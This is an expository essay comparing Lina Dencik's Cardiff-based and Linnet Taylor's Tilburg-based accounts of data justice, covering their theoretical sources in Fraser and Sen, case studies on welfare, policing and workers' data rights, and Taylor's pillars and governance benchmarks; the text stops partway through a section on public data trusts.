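# Lina Dencik's and Linnet Taylor's conceptions of data justice compared

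## Where the idea of data justice came from

Data justice is the study of how collecting and using digital data affects fairness and inequality. Scholars in several disciplines use the term, though not always with the same meaning. Lina Dencik, who studies surveillance and political activism, developed one influential account with Arne Hintz, Joanna Redden and Emiliano Treré at the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University in Wales. Another account comes from Linnet Taylor, who works on data ethics, law and policy at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. In *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* (2021), the Alan Turing Institute counted the Cardiff and Tilburg work as the "first wave" of scholarship in the field.

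Neither Dencik's group at Cardiff nor Taylor's at Tilburg can clearly claim to have coined the phrase "data justice". A consumer organisation called Data Justice had existed in the United States since 2015, and Richard Heeks and Jaco Renken were writing about data justice in international development by 2016. Both groups built research programmes around the phrase. Dencik and her colleagues came to it through research on protest and state surveillance, and Taylor through research on poverty.

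### Datafication and the limits of privacy

Both accounts start from datafication, the process by which more and more of social life becomes digital data that organisations collect, analyse and act upon. A mobile phone, for instance, leaves a record of where its owner goes and how much airtime she buys. In an interview, *Global Data Justice* (Taylor, Richterich and Abend, 2019), Taylor recounts that researchers have claimed they can infer income poverty from airtime purchases and the integration of refugees from their movements. Governments and companies then act on such inferences. Data systems increasingly shape decisions about welfare, education, crime, work and who may cross a border, according to the final report on Dencik's later research grant, *Data Justice* (on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research results).

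Privacy and data protection were the obvious response. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, gives individuals rights over information about themselves and requires consent or some other legal ground for collecting it. Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero, in *Data justice* (2022), explain that some scholars found this too narrow because many data systems look for patterns across whole populations and sort people into groups. A woman could agree to all the data a system holds about her and still lose out because of what it has inferred from other people who resemble her, and her individual rights give her little power to challenge that.

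Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero hold that the burdens of mass data collection fall overwhelmingly on poor and marginalised groups, whereas much of the early alarm about it implied that it affected everyone equally. A debate that sets security and efficiency against privacy largely leaves out this difference and the question of who gains from a system.

Privacy law is still useful, because a rule that stops an agency from collecting data also stops the sorting that would have followed. The complaint is about the problems that remain even when the law works as its drafters intended.

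### Activists after Snowden

The Cardiff work grew out of the argument over privacy that followed Edward Snowden's leaks. In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents from Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency. The documents showed that the agency and its British counterpart, GCHQ, were collecting communications data in bulk. They also showed that the two governments had monitored organisations such as Amnesty International and UNICEF, and that GCHQ had tracked visitors to the WikiLeaks site.

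Opponents of this surveillance responded mainly with software and law. Programmers promoted encryption tools, and volunteers ran "crypto-parties" to teach people to use them. British digital rights groups formed a coalition called Don't Spy On Us, while campaigners took GCHQ to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which ruled some of the agency's activities unlawful. Dencik, Hintz and Cable asked in *Towards data justice?* (2016) whether this response had reached anyone besides specialists.

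Between March and June 2015 they interviewed 11 activists in the UK, eight in person and three over Skype, for about an hour each. The interviewees came from groups as different as Greenpeace, the Trades Union Congress, the Muslim Council of Wales and ACORN, which organises communities around housing. The researchers deliberately left out digital rights groups, and within each organisation they avoided people who ran its technical systems.

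Most of the activists knew a good deal about surveillance, largely because undercover police had a long record of infiltrating British protest groups. The leaks came as little surprise to them, although the scale of the programmes exceeded what many had expected. Only Greenpeace overhauled its communications as a direct result. (CAGE, which campaigns for the rights of victims of the "war on terror", later made significant changes too, but after the interviews had ended.)

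Few of the others used encryption routinely. Some said they lacked the technical skill or the time. Others felt that encryption clashed with the kind of organisation they wanted to be. A trade unionist pointed out that unions are open mass movements whose messages anyone can find, and an activist from the Stop the War Coalition said the group had nothing to hide. Several interviewees instead watched what they said online. Campaigns also depended on the same kind of data collection that worried them. An ACORN activist described NationBuilder, a program that pulls supporters' social media profiles into a campaign database, and an anti-austerity campaigner described an app that sent out Facebook invitations 500 at a time.

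On the whole, the activists saw resisting surveillance as somebody else's job. "I don't think it's for us to campaign on surveillance," an anti-fracking activist said.

The sample was eleven people, most of whom the researchers found through existing contacts, so it cannot show how common these attitudes were. It also excluded digital rights campaigners, which means it would tend to contain people who leave digital rights to others. The activists' reasons are more informative than the finding itself. Easier software might have helped those who lacked the skill, but not those who thought that secrecy was at odds with their politics or that the subject belonged to a different movement.

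Dencik and colleagues introduced data justice to close this gap. They used the term for the implications that "data-driven processes at the core of surveillance capitalism" have for people pursuing "substantive social and economic justice claims". Surveillance capitalism is Shoshana Zuboff's name for an economy in which companies earn money by predicting and modifying human behaviour. The definition covers the direct effects of surveillance on activists, such as repression and self-censorship, but also the use of data to govern everyone else. If data systems help to determine who gets welfare or how employers treat their workers, an anti-poverty group or a trade union has a stake in those systems even if nobody is spying on it.

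This definition marks out a field of inquiry but gives no test for telling a just use of data from an unjust one. The three researchers acknowledged that the larger task lay beyond their article, and Dencik and others at Cardiff took it up in later work.

### Being counted and being left alone

Taylor started from a different problem. She did her doctorate at the Institute of Development Studies in Brighton, with fieldwork in Ghana on the spread of digital technology, and from 2014 to 2016 she worked in Amsterdam on ethical frameworks for using big data in development policy. In her 2019 interview she traces her idea of data justice to a conflict between two academic fields whose researchers were not talking to each other.

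Mobile phones became widespread in lower-income countries around 2005. Researchers could then study how people there moved, traded and behaved without visiting, and phone companies and large technology firms began to take part in development research for the first time. Many development scholars and practitioners welcomed the change, with good reason. Large numbers of people in these countries have no birth certificate, no registered title to land and no access to formal banking. A government with little data on them will struggle to serve them or hear their political demands, so better data seemed likely to help with both.

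Scholars of surveillance had argued the other side for years, warning that visibility gives power to whoever does the watching and makes manipulation and exploitation possible. But most of their research concerned rich countries, where the technology was most advanced. Taylor cites the Cardiff study of activists as an example of this warning, which places Dencik, Hintz and Cable on one side of the conflict she set out to address.

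Taylor thinks both sides have a point. She accepts that new sources of data are "fundamentally important" for representing poor people and meeting their needs. But she also insists that counting people in this way is surveillance, and that surveillance usually ends up serving control even when that was not its purpose. She gives the example of undocumented workers. An analyst who can identify these workers from their phone data has, in a sense, made an invisible group visible, but most of what happens to undocumented people once they are identified does them no good. Taylor also warns that people who object when the National Security Agency collects their own data for their protection should hesitate before recommending the same treatment for the poor.

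More data does not guarantee a fair picture. Devices, sensors and public records constantly produce data about people in wealthy cities. There is far less data about people in poorer places, so analysts often have to guess characteristics such as income or gender from indirect signs. If they never check these guesses, a policy based on them may miss the people it was meant for.

Taylor describes this as a tension between a right to be seen and counted and a right to be left alone, and she asks who gets to decide between them. Her answer, first set out in 2017, was a framework with three pillars: visibility, engagement with technology and non-discrimination.

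### Two grants with one name

In the 2017 call, Dencik and Taylor each won a Starting Grant from the European Research Council, the EU's funder of investigator-led research. Both projects used the acronym DATAJUSTICE, so they are easy to confuse.

Dencik's grant (no. 759903) funded a project at Cardiff, "Data Justice: Understanding datafication in relation to social justice", from 2018 to 2023. According to CORDIS, it aimed to explore what social justice means in an age of datafication, starting from the experiences of particular communities. Her team studied data systems used in the asylum process in the UK and Greece, in policing in the Netherlands, Belgium and the UK, and in workplaces in Greece, the Netherlands and the UK.

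Taylor's grant (no. 757247), held at Tilburg from March 2018 to February 2023, had a more constructive aim. In her proposal, also on CORDIS, she promised a conceptual framework for designing and governing data technologies, and said her team would test it in public debates in nine locations around the world. The fieldwork took place mainly in Kenya, Singapore and the humanitarian sector, according to the project's later report, *Global data justice in the era of big data*. A side project tested which trackers load on websites in more than 50 countries to map the global market in data.

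Taylor and Dencik led separate projects, but in 2020 they published a joint article, *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics*, which CORDIS lists among the results of Taylor's grant.

### Sen on capabilities, Fraser on abnormal justice

Taylor named the capability approach of Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, as the philosophical source of her proposal. Sen holds that justice concerns what people are actually able to do and be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) defines a "functioning" as something a person has achieved, such as being well nourished or educated, and a "capability" as the real opportunity to achieve it. "Conversion factors" are the personal, social and environmental conditions that determine what someone can do with her resources. Sen's best-known illustration compares two people with equal resources, one of whom has a disability.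 She may have to spend much of her share on a wheelchair, and even then she can go only where a wheelchair can go, so she has less freedom despite the equal distribution. Sen also declines to measure justice by how satisfied people feel, because those who live in deprivation often learn to expect little. He does not consider legal permission enough either, since a citizen with the right to vote lacks the capability if the nearest polling station is 200 kilometres away and she has no transport. The same reasoning applies to data, where a right to stay out of a database is worth little to someone who must be in it to claim welfare. Sen's approach is deliberately open-ended and does not by itself settle which capabilities matter most or who owes them to whom.

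Dencik's project started instead from the work of the American philosopher Nancy Fraser. In *Abnormal Justice* (2008), Fraser writes that in "normal" times people may disagree fiercely about what justice requires, but they share assumptions about what a claim of justice looks like. In "abnormal" times they lose that common ground and disagree about *what* justice concerns, *who* is entitled to it and *how* to settle such disputes. Fraser gives the example of a trade case in which an American company attacked Canada's environmental and labour laws as an illegal restraint on trade. The American arbitrator sided with the company on free-trade grounds. The Canadian dissented, citing Canada's right to govern itself, and the Mexican cast the deciding vote for the company, citing poor nations' right to development. Protesters outside denied that the tribunal had any legitimacy. Fraser sees some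 good in such confusion because it lets people raise injustices that the old assumptions hid, but it also leaves them without an agreed place to seek redress. She answers the "what" with a single standard, that social arrangements should let everyone take part in social life as peers. Poverty, low status and lack of political voice can each prevent this. Her answer to the "who" is that everyone subject to a structure of governance has a claim on it, whether or not they are citizens. For the "how", she wants open dialogue combined with institutions that can make binding decisions.

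Dencik, Jansen and Metcalfe, in *A conceptual framework for approaching social justice in an age of datafication* (2018), argue that datafication unsettles all of these questions at once. It is unclear whether data is a resource anyone could own and share fairly, whose claims count once data crosses a border, and whether the final decision should rest with a court, a government or a computational measure of fairness.

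## How the Cardiff lab understands data justice

The Cardiff lab starts with who commissions data systems and what they want from them. In their *Introduction to the special issue on Data Justice* (2019), Dencik, Hintz and colleagues describe data as the product of different "actors, interests and social forces". In *Governing AI and the democratisation of governance* (2025), Hintz gives the example of governments that use AI to detect benefits fraud rather than tax evasion, a choice made before anyone considers the software's accuracy.

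Such choices tend to harm people who have little say in them. Dencik and colleagues summarise two studies from the special issue that show how this happens. Silvia Masiero and Soumyo Das interviewed people in India who rely on the Public Distribution System, a subsidy scheme for the poor, after the government tied it to Aadhaar, its biometric population database. Officials presented Aadhaar as a way to make anti-poverty schemes more effective, but Masiero and Das found new legal, design-related and informational injustices. Sora Park and Justine Humphry found punitive policies built into the design of an automated compliance system at Centrelink, Australia's welfare agency.

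Both pairs studied welfare programmes, whose users are poor almost by definition, so their work can explain how datafication can hurt poor people but cannot show that poor people bear most of the harm overall. The lab relies on a wider literature for that claim, much of it about welfare, race and borders.

The lab concludes that analysis should start with the groups who carry these burdens and the history that put them in that position. This is why Dencik's project looked at asylum, policing and work. In 2018 Dencik and colleagues took the approach from Iris Marion Young, an American political philosopher who held that a sense of justice comes from listening to people rather than looking at them. They thought this was especially apt because big data seems to offer officials a way to govern without listening. Young also objected to the "distributive paradigm", which reduces justice to how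 much of some good each person gets. She wanted to know who makes the decisions and who does which work, since these help determine the distribution.

Starting with people also changes what counts as a remedy. An asylum seeker may have to stay in a country where she knows nobody because a database records that officials first took her fingerprints there. A more accurate database would not help her, though a change in asylum law might. In cases like hers, "definitions of problems and solutions may not actually be about data", as Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero put it.

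### Fraser's questions applied to data

The lab uses Nancy Fraser's distinction between the "what", "who" and "how" of justice to explain why people who object to a data system often cannot agree on what is wrong with it.

On the "what", Dencik and colleagues question the popular view that data is a resource, like oil, that belongs to the person it describes. They point out that data is social in origin. A message, for example, has a sender and a recipient, so it is hard to say whose data it is. Ownership would give people a claim against the companies that take their data, but it would not limit the power to sort people and make predictions about them. A company could pay a woman a fair price for her data and then use it to build a profile that leads a lender to refuse her a loan.

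Fraser's "who" concerns the distance between those who make decisions and those who live with them. Datafication widens this distance, because the organisations that collect and analyse data are seldom answerable to the people who produce it. Analysts also sort people into groups whose members do not know they have been grouped together. Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero cite the communication scholar Oscar Gandy, who argued that this weakens people politically, because they organise around experiences they know they share.

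The "how" of data justice concerns how disputes about justice should be settled. Technology companies now perform some functions that people used to associate with the state, and a court will struggle to review a decision if even the officials who made it cannot explain how their software works. Some computer scientists want to settle disputes with a mathematical definition of fairness, but they have not agreed on one, and it is unclear why they should be the ones to choose.

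The lab adopts Fraser's diagnosis, but its 2018 framework makes almost no use of her standard, participation as peers. The framework is therefore better at exposing disagreement than at resolving it.

### Bias as a structural feature

Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero call algorithmic bias a "structural feature" that comes from a long history of sorting and stigmatising populations. They reject the view in most technical work that bias is a fault. On that view, a system trained on records that contain past discrimination reproduces it, and developers then try to correct the data or the model.

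Predictive policing shows what they mean. Fenton (2023), in *Understanding Civic Participation and Realizing Data Justice*, describes research on software that uses historical crime data to forecast where crime will occur. The forecasts send police back to poorer, non-white neighbourhoods, and the extra scrutiny keeps the cycle going. This can happen without any malfunction because the software has learned from data that reflect where police look for crime.

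A system can be unjust even if its errors are spread equally. Suppose a model for detecting benefits fraud made errors at the same rate for every ethnic group. It would pass a common test of fairness, but it would still scrutinise only benefit claimants. Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero observe that computational definitions of fairness often assume that a system applies to everyone, whereas institutions often use these systems to target particular groups. Some activists therefore reject better algorithms as a goal. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a community group in Los Angeles, maps the institutions behind an algorithm in order to dismantle them.

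Technical repair still has value. In Sweden, a person's national identity number encodes the gender officials recorded at birth, so anyone who changes legal gender gets a new number and may lose access to their health records. Prejudice may explain why nobody planned for this, but a better-designed number would still help. The example comes from interviews that have shaped the Cardiff account more than most of the lab's own fieldwork has.

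### Decentring technology

For *Decentering technology in discourse on discrimination*, Gangadharan and Niklas (2019) interviewed 30 people from 28 European civil society organisations between August 2017 and March 2018. They planned to ask about algorithmic discrimination, but widened their questions after four pilot interviewees did not understand or identify with the term.

Organisations that worked with Roma, migrants, poor people or LGBTQ people talked mostly about police violence, hate speech and unequal access to services. The cases they raised about data were low-tech. Local police in Sweden had compiled a register of Roma that grew to cover the whole country. A Polish city had tried to set up a database of homeless people that the courts and police could consult. In Britain, an agreement to share National Health Service data with the Home Office led many migrants to avoid healthcare.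 The interviewees traced all of this to old stereotypes and stigma. Several wanted more data about minorities, because without it they could not prove unequal treatment. Digital rights groups were wary of collecting more and tended to speak of privacy violations that harm everyone equally.

Gangadharan and Niklas say the first set of organisations "see through" technology to the oppression behind it. They recommend that researchers also "decentre" technology, by starting and ending with the marginalised group and treating an algorithm as one of many techniques of discrimination. They criticise data justice scholars, among others, for keeping technology at the centre, and cite the 2016 Cardiff study of activists as an example. The lab accepted this criticism and has repeated it since.

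The interviews do not fully support the phrase "see through", because some of these organisations had hardly encountered automated systems. One interviewee said of algorithmic discrimination, "Maybe things are already happening". The interviews do show that such groups become interested in technology when it harms the people they serve.

### Critique or ideal

If injustice is so deeply rooted, the question is whether data could ever be just. Dencik and colleagues gave two answers in 2019 and did not choose between them.

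On one reading, data justice is only a form of critique. Data is so central to present-day capitalism and its inequalities of power that the phrase "data justice" could seem "like an oxymoron". Treating data justice as a goal would then help to legitimise social structures that people first need to overturn. The term is still useful for drawing attention to historical struggles against inequality and domination, but it does not describe something that reforming data systems could achieve.

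Other scholars keep data justice as an ideal that guides reform. They start from what is possible under existing conditions and try to identify where and how data practices need to change, hoping the changes will together be emancipatory.

The case for critique alone depends on how closely data is bound up with capitalism, and an example in the special issue complicates it. Dorothy Kidd describes how Indigenous peoples have made their own maps since the 1970s to contest the extraction of resources from their land. Mapping is a form of data collection, and Kidd presents it as a tool of justice, at least when it is part of long-term political organising. A defender of the critical reading could answer, perhaps rightly, that these maps are a form of resistance and do not amount to a just data system, but would still be accepting that people can put data to good use well before capitalism ends.

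### Dencik's case for collectivity

Dencik, by then at Goldsmiths, University of London, later criticised how governments, companies and campaigners had used the language of justice. In *'Rescuing' data justice?*, Dencik (2025) argues that the dominant responses to datafication treat injustice as harm to individuals and expect the market to remedy it. She calls these tendencies individualisation and marketisation.

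She makes the charge against three kinds of response, drawing mainly on Europe:

- **Rights.** The General Data Protection Regulation gives its protections to the individual "data subject". Data trusts, in which an independent intermediary manages data on behalf of the people it describes, also start from personal data and individual control. Campaigners have tended to put privacy and free expression ahead of racism and poverty.
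- **Ethics codes.** Technology companies wrote guidelines about how individual practitioners should behave and left their business models alone. When ethics teams got in the way of commercial interests, companies often disbanded them.
- **Risk regulation.** The EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk and relies on safeguards such as impact assessments. Dencik thinks these measures absorb public concern and so help a European AI market to grow.

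Dencik acknowledges a case that complicates her criticism of rights. Dutch campaigners went to court over SyRI, a government system for profiling the risk of welfare fraud, and won on human rights grounds. The ruling benefited far more people than the claimants. Her argument therefore works best as a description of a tendency, with exceptions.

Dencik's title borrows from G. A. Cohen, a Marxist philosopher who wrote *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008) against John Rawls. Rawls applied his principles of justice to a society's main public institutions. Cohen replied that justice also concerns how people treat one another in the rest of their lives. Dencik takes from the wider Marxist tradition its suspicion of individual rights and its interest in exploitation. She therefore asks who has the resources to collect and use data and who merely supplies it.

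Dencik takes from feminist theorists, chiefly Young and Fraser, the idea that justice requires people to have the power to shape the conditions they live under. She also cites the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen, who argues that data production is relational, meaning that it affects whole populations, whose members may have competing interests. Because individual consent cannot balance those interests, Viljoen wants democratic institutions to do it.

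Cohen's complaint that Rawls asked too little of people outside public institutions gives this last step limited support, because it does not by itself favour collective bodies over individual rights. Viljoen's argument supports the step better, because it explains why a person acting alone cannot fix the problem.

### Data rights at work

Dencik's case for collective remedies is most concrete in the workplace. For *What do data rights do for workers?*, Dencik, Brand and Murphy (2024) reviewed union documents and interviewed officials from 15 British trade unions during 2021. Many unions had begun to campaign for workers' data rights. Prospect, which represents engineers and other specialists, wanted rights to privacy, equality and consultation, a right to disconnect, and a right to challenge automated decisions.

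A delivery driver whose van records where she stops and how she brakes can use individual rights to ask for her records and perhaps for an explanation of her score. But her consent means little, because she depends on the employer who is asking for it. If she wins a complaint, her colleagues may still have to file their own.

A union can negotiate for a whole workforce at once. The Communication Workers Union (CWU) negotiated an agreement that barred an employer from using driver safety data in disciplinary cases. It also accepted a "Scan In/Scan Out" system at Royal Mail on condition that the company would not link the data to pay. In Germany and Austria, works councils elected by employees can take part in decisions about workplace technology and even veto it. Virginia Doellgast and colleagues found that workforces in Europe were better able to shape or resist such technology where unions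 were strong and workers had formal rights of this kind.

But the interviewees acknowledged that bargaining has weaknesses too. A CWU official said that agreements with companies are not legally binding: "when they decide it no longer suits them, that's the end of it". The transport union TSSA had negotiated limits on vehicle trackers but could not get an agreement on body-worn cameras. Collective bargaining is also much less common in the private sector.

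Dencik and colleagues conclude that data rights are fully meaningful only alongside wider workplace democracy, and that without it they can distract from building worker power or legitimise oppressive technology. The sample leans towards this view, since union officials have reason to favour bargaining and the researchers did not interview workers. Works councils also owe much of their power to legislation, so the useful contrast is between rights that workers exercise individually and rights that they exercise collectively. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already leaves some room for collective rights, because Article 88 allows for collective agreements on workers' data.

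### Later work

Natalie Fenton, a colleague of Dencik's at Goldsmiths, has gone furthest in developing the account into a positive programme. Her research on small British civil society groups follows the advice to decentre technology. One group found that Facebook was showing its posts to only 1–2% of its page's followers unless it paid to reach more, but Fenton gives at least as much attention to laws and funding rules that discourage such groups from campaigning.

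Fenton keeps the structural critique and adds three criteria, all of which a just arrangement must meet. "Structural socio-economic parity" means breaking up concentrated ownership of media and technology. "Substantively meaningful democracy" means that users and workers govern shared data by their own rules. "Worker and environmental justice" would require an economy beyond capitalism. These criteria describe what a just arrangement would look like, which the critical reading of 2019 does not. They are less useful for choosing between two imperfect reforms, since neither would meet all three.

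McCann and Cruz-Santiago's proposal for "labour/data justice" is more practical. They draw on data justice scholarship in general, so only partly on the Cardiff lab's work. Like the lab, they worry about what datafication does to working life, but they also want to use data to make labour regulation more effective.

### The problem of writing rules

Both critics and admirers can find the account short on instructions. Data Smart Schools' *What is 'data justice'?* (2019), a sympathetic essay, concludes that better regulation is unlikely to solve the issues that data justice raises, which call instead for "protest, confrontation, disobedience and disruption". This offers little help to an official who must decide whether a welfare agency may use a risk score. She needs to know what error rate is tolerable, who may see the score and how a claimant can appeal. There is demand for such advice,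 and experts working with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an international initiative, produced a guide for policymakers called *Data Justice in Practice* (2025).

Hintz offers the lab's most constructive reply, which is to democratise governance. Citizens' juries and assemblies would bring members of the public, including people from affected communities, into decisions about data and AI. When the lab studied such exercises in the UK, it found that people without expertise could discuss the technology in sufficient depth and make recommendations, some of which directly influenced policy. Hintz admits that organisers have a lot of control over the discussion and usually keep the power to decide. His proposal also doesn't answer the official's question. She would know whom to consult, but the jury would still have to work out what a just rule looks like.

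Participation also requires a government that will listen. Akbari, in *The politics of data justice* (2025), objects that scholars have said little about what participatory remedies could mean under authoritarian rule. The Alan Turing Institute similarly criticised the first wave of data justice research for drawing mainly on Anglo-European ideas to define problems and propose solutions. The Cardiff researchers had called for more attention to Asia, Africa and Latin America in 2019, but the collective remedies they have developed in most detail still depend on independent unions and on governments that tolerate them.

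## How Linnet Taylor understands data justice

Taylor wanted an account of data justice that people in very different countries could use, and she built it around a short list of freedoms. In 2017 she defined data justice as "fairness in the way people are made visible, represented, and treated" because of the digital data they produce. The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) quotes this definition in a guide for software developers.

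Suppose a health ministry uses phone records to estimate how many people live in a district, classes the district as well-off and decides not to build a clinic there. The estimate may miss people without phones, the classification may be wrong, and the decision may be unfair even if both are right. Taylor's definition covers all three problems but does not specify what fairness requires, so she added her three pillars.

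Each pillar pairs a freedom to take part with a protection from harm. In the grant proposal on CORDIS, Taylor showed the two sides with brackets, writing "(in)visibility" and "digital (dis)engagement". She argued that law, informatics and development studies had dealt with these problems separately, and that privacy and the choice not to use a technology belonged in the same framework as representation and access to data. GPAI and the Alan Turing Institute set out the pairs in much the same way:

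| Pillar | Freedom to take part | Protection from harm |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Access to representation through data | Privacy of personal information |
| Engagement with technology | A share in the benefits of data | Autonomy in choosing technology |
| Non-discrimination | The ability to challenge bias | Prevention of discrimination |

### Visibility

In her 2019 interview, Taylor argues that people should be visible through data when this benefits them and is reasonable under the social contract, the terms on which they accept a state's authority. *Governing data and artificial intelligence for all* (Lopez Solano, Martin and colleagues, 2022), which Taylor co-wrote, gives voter registration, welfare payments and public health as examples. People should also be able to withdraw from systems that make them visible to exploit them, such as commercial profiling.

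Taylor discusses the social contract because she thinks companies have changed it. Someone who fills in a census form knows that the state has her answers. But her phone records her movements as she goes about her day, a company analyses the records, and a government may act on the results. Taylor doubts that this three-way relationship is as legitimate as the older one between citizen and state.

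Taylor asks researchers who search for undocumented workers in phone records to test their methods and to admit the likely harm. Testing alone could make things worse for the workers, because a more accurate method would find more of them. This is a problem for the view that better data is the answer.

Her two conditions can also conflict. A landlord who hides his rental income does not benefit when the tax office finds it in his bank data, yet most people would call that visibility reasonable. The pillar therefore depends on agreement about what a state may ask to know, and Taylor leaves this to public debate.

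### Engagement with technology

Taylor argues that people should have more equal access to technology, but should not have to go online to exercise their rights as citizens. A school or a police force should not be able to insist that people contact it through WhatsApp or Facebook, because their data would then pass to a private company and circulate in ways that may exploit them. Her rule is that if people cannot choose whether to deal with an institution, those dealings should not involve the commercial sale of their data. A school that sends its official notices over WhatsApp would break this rule, but a group of parents who use it to arrange lifts would not, since anyone can leave the group.

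In a 2019 article for computer scientists, Taylor adds two cases with higher stakes. Some people have to use social media to get a national identity document, and some asylum seekers have to give their biometrics to a private company to register. Taylor regards these people less as users of data technologies than as "being used by them".

Offering an alternative may not be enough. A school could post letters to parents who refuse WhatsApp, but if the letters arrive two days after the messages, refusing puts those parents at a disadvantage. The school may have to use a messaging service that does not depend on selling data. Lopez Solano and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from this pillar. They want ways of collecting and using data that do not serve the business models of large technology companies, and they want civil society organisations to have a central role in governing data.

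### Non-discrimination

Taylor puts at least as much weight on the duty of governments to prevent discrimination by data systems as on people's ability to challenge it. A woman cannot contest a profile she does not know exists. Greater transparency would help her only if she had the time and knowledge to act on what she learned.

For the same reason, Taylor is wary of calls for "data literacy". She accepts that education helps people take part in public debate, citing the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire. But she thinks such calls often shift responsibility onto people who cannot follow their data through the market. She says the market is opaque "by design, not by accident", and that some of the governments that should regulate exploitative practices have approved them.

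Taylor's remedy relies on governments. Lopez Solano and colleagues want public and ideally democratic institutions to hold data users to account, and they reject self-regulation by companies. But governments sometimes discriminate too. Swedish police officers, for example, compiled the register of Roma that campaigners described to Gangadharan and Niklas. When the state runs the system, this protection depends on courts or other bodies independent enough to stop it.

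### What Sen contributes

Sen's capability approach explains why each pillar has two sides. A capability is a real opportunity, which a person may decline to use. In Sen's comparison, a person who fasts and a person who starves both go without food, but only the first could have eaten. Similarly, a man who keeps his name off a register and a man whom officials neglected to register are equally invisible, but only the first is free in the sense that matters to Taylor.

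The approach also looks beyond legal rights, since a right to read medical records online is no use to a patient without an internet connection. Sen's third contribution is the idea that people should work out which capabilities matter through what he called "public reasoning". Taylor says that a just approach to governing data may emerge in the same way.

Fernández Nuez (2025) reviews the approach's well-known weaknesses in *Data and the sensorium, or what data can teach us about ourselves*. She argues that it shifts much of the question of wellbeing away from governments and towards individuals. Sen's refusal to list basic capabilities also makes justice hard to measure, though the philosopher Martha Nussbaum did list ten. Some critics deny that the approach is a theory of justice, because it offers ways to evaluate a situation but does not prescribe what to do about it.

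Fernández Nuez gives Sen's answer to this last objection, which is that the aim is to make unjust situations less unjust, and this does not require a picture of perfect justice. That seems right, since one can judge that a school with a postal option treats parents better than a school without one, and do so without imagining an ideal school. But Sen's answer does not settle who has to pay for the postage. Taylor's third pillar partly fills this gap by giving governments a duty to act, though the capability approach alone does not explain why the duty is theirs.

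### Why the framework is global

Taylor's main argument for a global framework is that data crosses borders more easily than law does. People everywhere use services from the same few companies, which trade and combine the resulting data in a worldwide market. She says researchers know almost nothing about the size or workings of this market, in contrast to the stock market. Many countries have passed data protection laws on the European model, but Taylor expects many of these laws to be "fairly toothless" because the countries have little capacity to enforce them. She compares the problem to climate change because an unregulated data market anywhere affects people elsewhere.

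She also argues that what happens to people with little power tends to spread. If biometric identification works on refugees, other authorities are likely to adopt it for everyone else. Taylor therefore wants to use extreme cases to settle general limits, such as the World Food Programme's partnership with Palantir, a data analysis company she calls a "surveillance giant". In her view, if each scandal is dealt with separately, new ones will keep appearing.

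An obvious objection to common rules is that countries disagree about what is acceptable. Taylor points out that China's Social Credit System seemed, in reports up to 2019, to cause much more anxiety in the West than in China. She takes this anxiety as evidence that Westerners fear the power governments and companies could gain by combining what they know, not as a sign that one side has misunderstood the system. People may also describe privacy or autonomy in different words and still want similar things. Whether their concerns overlap enough to support common rules is an empirical question that she designed her project to investigate.

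### Fieldwork, then debate

In the first of the project's two stages, researchers did ethnographic fieldwork, observing and talking to people at length in their own surroundings, to learn how they experienced datafication. They looked especially for "moments of truth", a term Taylor borrowed from Esther Görnemann of Vienna University of Economics and Business. These are moments when people notice that nobody is governing data adequately and start to say how it should be governed. Examples include Snowden's leaks and the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a company that misused data in election campaigns around the world.

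In the second stage, the researchers planned to discuss what these cases had in common with people affected by data systems, technology developers and policymakers. Taylor wanted dialogue and said that "naming and shaming" was not the aim. Including the companies makes practical sense because they run many of the systems. But they can send lawyers and engineers to a debate and a refugee usually can't, so a fair discussion would need some way to correct for this.

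Taylor called the pillars a hypothesis, which left them open to revision. In *Socializing Data Value*, her colleagues De Souza and Martin (2021) considered whether data governance could use a different kind of rule, the peremptory norm. International law has a small set of these norms, which allow no exceptions, such as the bans on genocide, torture and apartheid. De Souza and Martin planned to ask workshop participants what should be off limits in the digital world, who could agree on it and how anyone would enforce it. A ban of this kind would apply whatever an individual had chosen or consented to.

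### From three pillars to four benchmarks

The larger revision came in the 2022 study, which Taylor and three colleagues wrote at the request of the European Parliament's panel on science and technology. They restated the pillars and derived from them four benchmarks for judging a system of data governance. In *Governing artificial intelligence means governing data*, Taylor, de Souza and colleagues (2025) then described the benchmarks as a "reformulation" of the 2017 agenda for an age of AI. Questions about data had often concerned an individual's rights and control. The 2022 study explains that AI called for a reformulation because it also raises questions about the claims of whole groups and about how to preserve public values when private companies develop most of the technology.

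The benchmark on public infrastructure and public goods tests whether a system's benefits go mainly to the public and whether public services keep working. In 2012 South Africa handed the distribution of welfare payments to a technology company, CPS. According to Lopez Solano and colleagues, CPS channelled deceptive offers from its subsidiaries to welfare recipients and left many of them destitute. The authorities could not effectively fix this because they had come to depend on the company.

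Inclusiveness concerns whose interests count. A system is not inclusive if it protects only citizens, or if its designers assume that everyone is equally able to claim their rights. Lopez Solano and colleagues identify migrants, people suspected of crimes and welfare recipients as groups that designers commonly disregard.

The benchmark of contestability and accountability requires a system to allow for people who object or refuse, and to offer them redress. The researchers applied it to the draft of the EU's AI Act that lawmakers were then discussing. The draft relied mainly on transparency and informed consent to control software that infers emotions from people's faces, on the grounds that people who knew about the software could "step back". But job applicants and students can step back only by giving up the job or the exam, which Lopez Solano and colleagues call "forced consent". Taylor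 and colleagues make the same point more generally when they write that "contestability is a question of power, not design", a line Hintz quotes in his reply to their paper.

Global responsibility tests whether lawmakers have considered the effects of their rules abroad. The EU's rules spread because other countries must align with them to trade with it. They can also change what people elsewhere demand. When WhatsApp announced in 2021 that it would share more data with Facebook, users in Europe could opt out but users in India could not, and the Indian government cited this difference when it asked the company to withdraw the policy. The researchers want the EU to avoid setting harmful precedents and to leave room for other legal traditions, rather than export its laws as templates.

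### Testing a data trust

Data trusts are a good test of the benchmarks because they sound fair. Lopez Solano and colleagues examine public data trusts, in which a public institution replaces the independent intermediary and promises consultation, strong accountability and collective benefits. It may even require companies to hand over data they collected privately. Barcelona popularised the idea with a digital plan launched in 2018. The city put "data sovereignty" clauses in its public service contracts and joined Amsterdam in DECODE, a project that built three pilots.

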